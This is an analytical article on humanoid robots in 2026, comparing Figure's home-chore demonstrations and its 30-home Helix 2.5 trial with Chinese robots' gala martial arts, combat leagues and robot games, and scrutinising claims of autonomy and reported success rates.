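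By contrast, Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the "really, really core unsolved problem in robotics" and that solving it would unlock more than 90% of the value. He thinks robotics companies should build up skills that last five to ten minutes, and he expects general-purpose AI companies to handle long-range planning. LeCun calls that kind of planning, in which a person decides to catch a plane before working out how to get to the lift, completely unsolved.

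The evidence favours Gervet's view of what currently holds robots back. Physical Intelligence's robots failed in nearly half their attempts at short chores that required hardly any planning. Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, gave Understanding AI another example of what remains difficult: a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may fail when the next backpack has buckles. Progress on this is quick, though. On 20 August 2026 Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild soon announced one that could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video.

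It is less certain that the planning can wait for somebody else. Understanding AI doubts that the two can be cleanly separated, since people often discover in the middle of a job that they need a different plan. For example, a person who opens a cupboard and finds it full looks for another shelf. In Helix 02, System 2, the slow layer, would presumably make that decision, and System 1 would have to abandon a movement it had already begun. Figure's kitchen video doesn't show this happening.

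## The February 2026 martial arts displays and the case for stunts

Three days after Adcock said on TBPN that Figure was years ahead of Chinese makers, four of those makers appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television programme. It aired live on 16 February 2026, almost three weeks after Figure's kitchen video. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026), humanoid robots featured prominently in the first three sketches. Noetix's robots joined actors in a comedy, MagicLab's danced with singers, and Unitree's performed martial arts.

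Unitree put 24 of its small G1 robots on stage with students from the Henan Tagou martial arts school. CGTN (2026), which belongs to the state broadcaster behind the gala, lists vaults over tables, consecutive backflips on one leg, and two steps up a wall followed by a backflip. The robots also wielded staffs, swords and nunchaku close to the children. For the highest flips, launchers threw the robots two to three metres into the air. A robot that drops two metres lands at more than 20 kilometres per hour, so these flips tested how well the robots absorb impact with their legs rather than how high they can jump.

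Unitree began preparing in November. Its founder and chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said that his team and the gala's directors went through martial arts from around the world and picked dozens of moves, as Cheng reports in *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?* The robots learned the moves much as other robots learn dances, from recorded movement and practice in simulation. Wang's team ran hundreds of millions of simulated trials for the launched flips before adjusting them on real robots. The engineers then matched each move to the music and the human performers to within a tenth of a second. At their top running speed of four metres per second, the robots cover 40 centimetres in that time, so good timing alone could not keep 24 of them in formation.

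Errors in position also build up. A robot that lands five centimetres off after each of ten flips may end up half a metre from its mark. Unitree Robotics' *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) explains that, hundreds of times a second, each robot combined its sense of its own movement with readings from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to work out where it was. It then moved back towards its mark while still performing. A central system kept the group synchronised.

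During a "drunken boxing" routine, a robot collapsed and sprang back up, which Reuters reported as an innovation in fault recovery. Wang said the fall was a scripted part of the story. The director, Chi Yuhan, got the idea from footage of a robot falling in rehearsal, according to Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026).

### "Fully autonomous"

Unitree advertised the show as the world's first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoids. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* (2026) repeated the description as fact. The Daily Dot (2026) did too, but added that some remained sceptical.

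According to Unitree, nobody steered the robots during the show, and each one corrected its own balance and position, but people had chosen the moves, the story and the timing. Georg Stieler, who heads robotics at the consulting firm Stieler, told reporters that the robots had trained for the routine hundreds or thousands of times and that "you could not just tell them to change direction". He also said that such dances involve "very little environmental perception" (Taipei Times, 2026). The robots' use of lidar to locate themselves on the stage is a partial exception, and it counts against Adcock's description of Chinese robots as open loop. Unitree does not say that the robots tracked the children, though, so the children's safety may have depended on everyone keeping to the routine.

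Figure had used the same two words for its dishwasher video. In both cases they rule out a remote operator, but we can't tell from them how the robot would have responded if somebody had moved a table or a bowl.

### The robot combat league

The combat league that eWeek contrasted with Helix 02 is the Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend, or URKL. *China Launches World's First Humanoid Robot Combat League* (Jungco, 2026) reports that EngineAI launched it on 9 February. EngineAI lends every team a T800, the robot that kicked the company's chief executive in December, and offers the champions a gold belt worth about $1.44 million.

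The league held its opening fight in Shenzhen on 16 July, five months after eWeek made the contrast. *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*, from Modern Robotics & A.I., reports that more than 200 teams applied and 32 qualified. Under EngineAI's rules for the knockout stage, a kick to the head or neck earns five points, any other kick two and a punch one. A fallen robot has 30 seconds to get up. In the opener, Matador beat White Eagle three rounds to two. Bouts followed in Shanghai in September and Nanjing in November.

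A fight could test a robot's intelligence better than a dance does, because an opponent doesn't follow a script, but only if the robot chooses its own punches. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots battle it out in Shanghai* (2026) said AI controlled every move. But the rules also allow remote control, and EngineAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, has said only that most of the company's own events are autonomous. Operators step in when a robot can't get up or when its vision locks onto the wrong target, such as a camera operator. Roboxing, an independent tracker, says no league has yet shown a fully autonomous fight under match conditions.

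Global Times' *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on* (2026) reports that a robot in the opener lost its head, along with the sensors in it, and kept throwing punches. The organisers rightly presented this as proof of durability. The incident also suggests that the punches didn't depend much on what the robot could see, unless sensors in its body were enough or a person was helping.

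### Motors, balance and falls

Wang's main argument for stunts, as he told the state broadcaster, is that "performances, running and martial arts are all about making robots more stable" so that they can do work that helps people. Pan Helin, an analyst in Beijing, said that fights test "motion control, dynamic balance, and impact resistance" in ways simulation can't fully reproduce. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, put the saving in development time at more than 30%, but Jungco does not report how he arrived at the number. Another advantage of the league, according to Humanoid.guide's *EngineAI opens URKL humanoid combat league in Shenzhen*, is that all the teams use the same model of robot. If one team keeps winning, the reason is probably its software.

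Wang goes further and calls mobility a "necessary prerequisite" for useful robots, but it isn't necessary for many chores. Physical Intelligence's robots tidied strangers' homes in 2025 on wheels, without having to balance. Stieler objects that skill at dancing has "little bearing on reliability in unstructured environments", and that dexterity is improving more slowly than locomotion. Jungco also mentions experts who feared that a focus on combat would draw effort away from industrial and service robots, which have to work for long periods.

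The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, gave both sides of the argument over stunts new evidence. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that 2,056 robots competed in 51 events. The fastest robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, and Live Science (2026) lists a 400-metre run in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* reports that the best standing high jump rose from 96 centimetres in 2025 to 2.88 metres. The robots had more trouble stopping, and several sprinters, including the champion, hit a padded barrier after the finish, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Novak (2026), in *The Best Robot Fails From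 the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*, describes a robot that burst into flames, a high jumper whose head came off and a weightlifter that crashed into a table. Huawei, a partner of the Games, told SBS that more than 40% of the events required full autonomy, so more than half did not. The programme also included household service contests, but the headlines were about the sprinters. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that professional robot builders consider sprinting the easy part.

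Recovery from falls has a more direct use at home, because any walking robot will sometimes fall. The gala is weak evidence that a robot can recover from an accidental fall, since the robot there fell on cue, presumably into a position it had practised getting up from. The fights are better evidence because an opponent can knock a robot down at any angle, but Zhao's operators take over when it can't get up. Being able to get up also doesn't prevent a robot from injuring someone it falls on.

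### Coordination and grip

CGTN argues that the system that coordinated the gala robots could do the same for robots in inspection, warehouse sorting and assembly. Wang calls the technology "very practical". Geopolitechs cites an industry observer who counters that the gala is a "comfort zone" for robots, with level floors and steady lighting. This slightly understates the difficulty of the show, which included tables, a wall and changing stage terrain. But Unitree knew in advance where everything would be and what each robot should do next. In a warehouse, a parcel that arrives late or in the wrong place can force several robots to change their plans. Group coordination is also of no use to a family with one robot.

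The gala robots kept hold of their staffs while people pushed and pulled on them. CGTN says the same hand control, which yields to outside forces without letting go, would help with assembly and domestic work. It might, because a household robot also has to cope when somebody bumps its arm. But a staff is stiff, sturdy and always the same shape. A robot can grip it much harder than it could grip a wine glass without breaking it, so the routine doesn't show that the robot can judge how hard to squeeze an unfamiliar object.

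### Customers, investors and the state

The commercial argument for stunts is easier to support. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Reuters, "In an early market, attention becomes a resource." Wang said that orders rose sharply and strained production in 2025 as Unitree became better known, so the company built up stock before the 2026 show. After the show, TechRadar (2026) reported order backlogs for some of the robots, and the China Daily article *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala* (Cheng, 2026) reported a surge in holiday rentals.

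One problem is that demand for shows encourages companies to stage more of them. Geopolitechs suggests that investors had realised a robot's main business "might actually be performing", since stages and trade fairs seem to raise money more effectively than factory work. Caixin Global (2026) noted that industrial and consumer uses remained limited despite the spectacle. Wang largely agreed. Unitree has promoted humanoids for car factories since 2024, but he said mass deployment had not happened because robots often can't match people's efficiency.

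The gala also serves the Chinese government. Stieler said that companies on its stage gain government orders, investor attention and market access, and he was struck by "the directness of the pipeline from industrial policy to prime-time spectacle". President Xi Jinping met Wang weeks after the 2025 show and had met five founders of robotics startups within a year. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, called the 2026 broadcast "a prime-time industrial signal" and noted that it came shortly before the annual parliamentary meetings due to approve China's next five-year plan.

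Companies can use such a signal to judge where public money is likely to go, but not whether the robots work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said Beijing uses these performances to "dazzle domestic and international audiences". Zhang herself cautioned that makers can program and rehearse a stage act in advance, and a later article from her university, UTS (2026), said the gala had not proved humanoids "ready for prime time". The displays could also attract too much money. More than 150 companies in China were making humanoids by then, and Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Robots Can Now Run Up Walls*, mentions that Chinese regulators had warned of a bubble.

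### Backflips, dishwashers and the public

Reporters covering the gala rarely connected it with Figure. The Reuters, Taipei Times, Live Science and Daily Dot articles don't mention the company, and the first two present Tesla as the American rival. Tangermann came closest, writing that household chores could prove "far more difficult" than a rehearsed fight and ending with a link to his January article, which had compared the dishwasher video with backflips.

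Viewers brought up housework without prompting from Figure. The Daily Dot quotes one who didn't need a dancing robot but wanted one that "stacks/unstacks the dishwasher", and Tangermann quotes another who asked for cleaning and laundry. Reporters pick such comments because they are funny or fit the story, so the quotes don't show how many viewers felt that way.

The gala also included housework. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) describes a Galbot robot that folded clothes, cracked walnuts, picked up broken glass and put sausages on skewers. Xinhua credited it with "autonomous decision-making" but gave no success rate or number of attempts, the same omissions The Decoder had criticised in Figure's release. A Chinese robot folding laundry on the same programme as the fights makes the national contrast that eWeek drew the week before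 look even weaker.

The audience figures don't allow a fair comparison between the two kinds of video. CGTN (2026) reported 23.063 billion views of the gala within China, or about 16 for every person in the country, so the total must count repeated and partial viewing across many platforms. TechRadar compared that total with the Super Bowl's 137.8 million live viewers, but the gala's average live audience of 325 million is a much better match. Both gala figures come from the broadcaster and cover a whole evening of songs and comedy, whereas Figure released a four-minute film online. CGTN also reported that AI and humanoid robots drew 21% of "total attention", but didn't explain how this was measured.

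Sales are easier to compare. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped over 5,000 of the more than 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to the research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026). These numbers predate both the dishwasher video and the 2026 gala, so they can't show which won more customers. They also don't show that the robots were useful at home, because much of Unitree's business is in research, education and performances. One woman who watched a helper robot sort the shoes at her door told Fortune it was "amazing", but not very efficient and too big for a small house.

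### Wang's forecasts

Wang has been more cautious about home robots than his company's shows might suggest. On the night of the gala, he said that Unitree could program a robot to work well in one particular place, but that "every household environment is different" and nobody can write a separate program for each home. He expected robots to be used first for guided tours and in fairly fixed industrial settings.

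He also has an unusually clear test for robotics' "ChatGPT moment", when the technology becomes broadly useful. According to The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'*, he defined it in November 2025 as completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, without prior training for those places. This is a demanding test of generalisation but lenient on reliability, because a robot could pass while failing about one chore a day for a family that asked for five.

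His timetable has become longer. In August 2025 he expected the breakthrough within five years at the latest, and in April 2026 CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) reported that he thought it could come within two to three. On 20 August 2026, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, he gave two to three years as the fastest case and five or even ten as the slowest. In the same speech he said the industry was "marching towards" the moment (RTHK, 2026), so journalists could accurately cite him in headlines that called it either near or years away.

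The speech came a day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading in Shanghai. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, contrasts Unitree's value of $66 billion after trading opened with investors' 2025 valuation of Figure at $39 billion. A 460% rise from Unitree's listing value of $9 billion gives only about $50 billion, so $66 billion was probably a brief peak. The shares then fell about 19% the next day and 2% the day after. If they fell from the $50 billion level, Unitree ended the week worth about $40 billion, close to Figure's 2025 valuation.

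Wang had little to gain from dampening that enthusiasm, so his caution is more credible than a rival's would be. He told the conference that Unitree's robots were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task. He also said their movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". An error of that size would make a robot fumble the stem of a glass, though it usually wouldn't ruin a backflip landing.

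## Later tests in unfamiliar homes, March to December 2026

The Decoder and others had raised doubts about unfamiliar kitchens and unreported failures, and Figure took nearly eight months to respond with data. In the meantime, it released two more videos of Helix 02 doing chores, first in a living room and then in a bedroom.

### A living room in March, a bedroom in May

The living room video, which eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* (2026) covered on 11 March, shows one robot cleaning and tidying a whole room. It sprays a dirty surface and wipes it with a towel, scoops toy blocks from a table into a bin, and tosses a pillow back onto the couch. It also picks up a remote control, turns it in its hand and presses the button to switch off the television. Much of what was new was how the robot manages when its hands are full. In the kitchen it had used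 its hip and foot, but here it throws the towel over its shoulder or clamps the bin under one arm to free its hands for the next job.

Figure wrote that living rooms change constantly and that objects lie scattered in unpredictable places, but it did not say that the robot was new to this living room or how many attempts it made. As in the kitchen, the robot had probably trained in the room where Figure filmed it.

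In the bedroom video, two robots running Helix 02 tidy up in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up clothes, put headphones on a stand, close a book and push a chair under a desk. To throw something away, one robot stands on one leg and presses the bin's pedal with its other foot. Then they make the bed together. A duvet is a good test of closed-loop control because it changes shape with every pull, and each robot also has to adjust to the other's pulls.

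Figure says the robots ran the same policy, exchanged no messages and had no central planner, so each had to rely on its own cameras. It also says each robot "infers its partner's intent" from its movements, which is harder to confirm from the film. Two robots that had each learned one side of the same routine could look just as well coordinated if they reacted to the fabric. Figure could have tested this by stopping one robot halfway and filming what the other did. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* quotes Adcock as saying "they're better at it than most humans". Figure published no success rate to support this, and did not claim that the bedroom was unfamiliar.

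### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September Figure published *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, a report on tests in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure 03 robots running a new system, Helix 2.5, tried to make beds, fold towels and tidy away toys, and finished 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Physical Intelligence had tested its π0.5 model in three real homes the year before.

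The robots had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. For comparison, Figure ran another 420 trials with a version that lacked this training. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* gives the results for both versions.

| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
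| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last number as 9%, but its chart shows 8%. This error understates the improvement. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) repeats a rise of 522%, which matches an increase from 9% to 56%, but the counts give 577%.

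A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. A robot that put 14 of 15 toys in the basket failed, as did one that folded four towels well but left another on the table. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. There were therefore at most 183 such interventions, but the totals combine them with other failures, such as running out of time. For a family with small children, the number of safety interventions is probably the most important figure missing from the results.

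The robots may have handled each toy at least as well as each towel or piece of bedding, even though tidying toys had the lowest success rate, because that task has the most chances to fail. If each toy were an independent attempt, a robot would need to get about 94% of them right to clear 14 toys in 40% of its runs. The same calculation gives 89% for each towel, and 91% for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The five-point gap in success rate between beds and towels could easily be chance, with only 140 trials of each.

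If the results were independent, a household that asked for all three chores every day would find everything done about one day in six. On many of the other days, the robot would have done most of the work, and a person could finish the rest, such as picking up the last toy. How useful this partial work is depends on whether the robot stops safely when it fails.

### What was new to the robots

Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning that the robots got no further training for these homes. The company collected no data there beforehand, and the robots worked with the beds, sofas and tables already in each home. Figure bought the toys, towels and bedding separately. An AI model checked that these items did not appear in the data used to teach the three chores, and people reviewed its findings. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over floors and furniture, dropped the towels without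 arranging them and messed up the beds.

Figure had already trained the robots to do the chores. It had taught them to fold towels, for example, with data from other places. It also trained a separate version of the network for each chore and kept that version fixed for all 30 homes. No single network could therefore make the bed and then move on to the toys, though a buyer would expect that. The test measured whether a skill learned elsewhere carries over to an unfamiliar house and unfamiliar objects, which is what people had asked about in January.

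爱范儿 adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the people scoring a run did not know which version of the network was controlling the robot. Blinding matters for judgements such as whether a duvet is flat. 爱范儿 also reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, stressed that the robots had successes in all 30 homes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with an average of 14 trials per home, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time would almost never fail all of them. Even in a difficult home where it succeeded only one time in five, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

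Adcock (2026) also posted four hours of footage from the homes, a great improvement on a four-minute film, and the videos include mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that missed the last toy in a room, changed its angle and got it on the second try. The room took about a minute and a half, and a person handed the robot the basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that speed, the 87 successful towel runs alone would take over seven hours, so the four hours must also be a selection, unless Figure sped them up. Viewers have to rely on Figure's count for the runs that aren't shown.

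### Learning from other people's chores

Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights, whereas Helix 02 had started from a pretrained vision-language model. The first stage of training used only Index, and Figure then added data for each chore.

Figure pays people to upload videos through an app called Index, which it introduced quietly in May under another name and announced on 25 August. By then, according to 爱范儿, people in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos, and Figure had paid them $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. The company filters the videos, checks for cheating, removes duplicates, rebalances the collection and adds text descriptions. Every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks in 116 places. Physical Intelligence's tests had already suggested that such variety helps robots in new rooms.

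Figure says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index training data, but even that small share could amount to many hours of video. By September people were uploading about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At 1.90% of one day's uploads, a chore would have about 960 hours of video before filtering, twelve times the 80 hours from which Adcock said earlier robots had learned to fold towels.

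Figure kept the network design, the training method, the data for each chore and the tests the same with and without Index, so the jump from 8% to 56% must come from Index. But the version without Index was a weak baseline because it started from random weights, while neither Helix 02 nor π0.5 had started from scratch. The results therefore show that Index is far better than no preparation, but not that it is better than the ready-made vision-language model Figure gave up.

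Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for one of the same chores with data from the place where it would work. This comparison is closer to the question reporters asked in January. According to 华尔街见闻, Helix 2.5 had a similar success rate in the unfamiliar homes with half as much data for the chore. Figure summarised this as half the cost and 30 times the reach. The 30 is just the number of homes it rented, and the halved cost excludes Index, on which Figure spent millions.

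The comparison is also the closest thing we have to a success rate for Helix 02. Helix 2.5 reached 67% at best, so if the two were about equal, Helix 02 finished its chore in no more than roughly two out of three runs, even in a place where it had trained. That chore was not the dishwasher task, but the dishwasher task's chain of 61 actions is probably harder than making a bed, so the clean run in January is less likely to have been routine.

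Figure trained four models on growing amounts of Index data, the largest with eight times as much as the smallest, and measured each one's error in predicting a robot's next movement. The error fell smoothly each time the data doubled. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that Figure used the first three models to predict the error of the fourth and missed by 0.54% of the whole range. Researchers call this kind of regularity a *scaling law*. Scaling laws helped persuade AI companies that larger language models would be worth the money. Figure has arranged for at least $3.5 billion of computing power from the cloud company Nscale, starting in late 2027.

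However, the error in predicting movements could keep falling while the robots still failed at chores for other reasons, such as a poor grip or a toy hidden behind a sofa. A chart of finished chores against the amount of data would be better evidence, but the comparison in the homes covers only two amounts, none of Index and all of it. Figure wrote that it had not solved the problem of general-purpose humanoids and called the result first evidence that such skills can carry over to new places.

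### The missing dishwasher and other complaints

Figure did not repeat the dishwasher chore in the 30 homes. None of the three tasks took place at a sink or involved anything breakable, so we still don't know how its robots would do in another family's kitchen. As a rough guide, if each toy takes two actions, one to pick it up and one to drop it in the basket, the robots got about 97% of these actions right. At that rate, a robot would complete a chain of 61 actions, the number in the dishwasher chore, only about 14% of the time. Dishes could be easier or harder to handle than toys, and drawers and racks add other difficulties.

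Figure has at least replied about the plastic. GeekPark (极客公园) reports that Adcock answered Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics with a video of Helix 02 handling glass, but the video doesn't establish how many glasses the robot breaks.

The writer at 爱范儿 was disappointed that Figure had tested only three tasks and wanted to see robots wiping mirrors, sorting food and cooking. The article suggested that limited trials in homes would be attractive if the robot could do ten or twelve tasks with success rates of 80 to 90%. The Russian site TechInsider wrote that the robot's actions were still limited to a fixed programme. That is right if it means a fixed list of chores, but not if it means that the robot replays recorded movements, because it can step back and try a second grasp.

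Reporters also had doubts about the homes. Critics had complained that Figure always filmed in a well-lit show home, and to 极客公园's reporter the new videos still looked like 30 of them. 爱范儿 pointed out that a rented house may have no Lego on the carpet or charging cable down the side of the sofa, and that nobody wants to tidy up before the robot arrives. Figure's staff did make a mess, but only with the objects the robot was there to deal with, so the September test only partly answers Tangermann's question about messier homes.

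Other reports were more favorable than the results justified. Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, wrote that the robot had cleaned 30 homes with almost no problems, although there were 183 failures. Fox introduced the system as tackling the "holy grail" of robotics, a phrase Adcock had used in his announcement.

Zhao objected to the success rate. He wrote that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability, and a robot that fails almost half the time isn't reliable. His own company, Sunday, had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes. Each attempt involved a single garment, whereas Figure's robots had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. But at Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, so the longer task explains little of the gap. Different surroundings might explain more.

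Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder and former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that the rate proved robots trained by imitation don't generalise at all, because a system that generalises would work every time in a new place. 极客公园 thinks such impatience has something to do with GPT-6, which led some people in the industry to expect a model to try an unfamiliar task, identify its mistakes and correct them.

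Ensslen's definition mixes generalisation with reliability. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time in both familiar and unfamiliar homes generalises well but is unreliable. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 suggests a similar pattern, although it covers one chore and two different systems. If so, Zhao's criticism is the more serious one, and Figure needs to make its robots better at the chores in all homes, including familiar ones.

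### Retired robots in molten steel

Thirteen days after the Helix 2.5 report, Figure published a stunt of its own. The company explains in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that maintaining its Figure 02 robots no longer made sense and that it wanted to destroy them without revealing how they were built. Taking them apart would have occupied its engineers long enough to delay the next model, Figure 04. Arnold Schwarzenegger suggested melting them. Foundries in the United States and Mexico refused to let robots with lithium-ion batteries jump into their equipment, but one in Imatra, Finland, agreed.

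Figure's team trained a new network in simulation, using the movements of stunt artists as a reference. Robots then practised by jumping from the second floor of a company building onto airbags. In Finland the team had 24 hours and six batches of steel, each liquid for only about 20 minutes. A film crew recorded the robots jumping into a vat of the molten steel, and Figure is selling souvenirs made from the metal. The scene recalls the end of *Terminator 2*, in which Schwarzenegger's robot goes into molten steel.

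Figure's stated reason is a little hard to believe in full, since training a jump, shipping robots to Finland and making a film with Schwarzenegger also take time. Figure was plainly advertising, using the kind of attention that Unitree gets from backflips.

Most acrobatic robots learn their moves in much the same way. In January Figure had listed jumping first among the impressive but "not truly steerable" things that humanoids do. It later made robots jump, which was consistent with that statement because it had never said that jumps were impossible or not worth filming. But companies can no longer be divided into those that do chores and those that do stunts, if they ever could, because Figure now does both.

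The stunt lends some support to the view, reportedly Adcock's, that dancing is trivial compared with intelligent control. Figure taught a retired model to jump accurately for a single film, although the jump was easier than a gymnast's in that the robots didn't need to land well. Its newest robots, however, left at least one toy out of the basket in most runs, despite training on one of the largest collections of human video ever assembled for that purpose.

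### The apple test

On 18 November Elon Musk of Tesla said at the TomorrowX summit that most humanoid demonstrations were prearranged and that the robots could not do arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar places. For example, he said, a robot asked to pick up an apple from a table might no longer find the apple if the table was moved.

Adcock answered on 23 November with a 41-second video. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) describes a Figure 03 picking up an apple on request and putting it back. Staff then move the table and ask again, and the robot walks to the new spot and picks up the apple. Adcock said the robot was running Helix and acted zero-shot and fully autonomously. In *Figure AI*, an article for the technology site Notebookcheck, Müller remarked that Adcock had simply taken Musk at his word.

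In the video, a person changes the scene and the robot copes, which Figure's January release did not show. A robot that had stored the apple's position would have reached into empty air. But this was an easy version of the test, because the staff moved the table between two requests and the robot could pass by looking round the room again each time. Moving the apple while the robot was already reaching for it would have been harder. As with the dishwasher, we see one run and don't know how many others there were.

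Nobody independent checked the test. Figure chose the room, moved the table and filmed the result, and 快科技 noted that the claim of full autonomy could not be independently verified. Musk had proposed the test as an example in a talk, without specifying rules or a referee. He has a rival robot to sell, Optimus, and at the time had not shown it passing the test. He said that within one or two months Tesla would demonstrate what Optimus can really do, without staging or preprogrammed movements. That would mean by about mid-January 2027.

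The argument continued into early December. Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote on 6 December that Adcock had spent two weeks publicly challenging Musk while promising robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes. By comparison, the longest chores in the September test had a 15-minute limit.

By then nobody outside Figure appears to have published a measurement of its robots in homes. Journalists have watched them at the company's headquarters, and BMW has described their work in a factory, but every number from the 30 homes comes from Figure. The Korean, Chinese and French articles that report 56% all take it from the company's announcement, so they are not independent evidence for it. There is no particular reason to think Figure made the numbers up, and a company inventing results would be unlikely to report 183 failures. But Figure picked the homes, the chores and the rules, so even a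 small independent test could still reveal something new.
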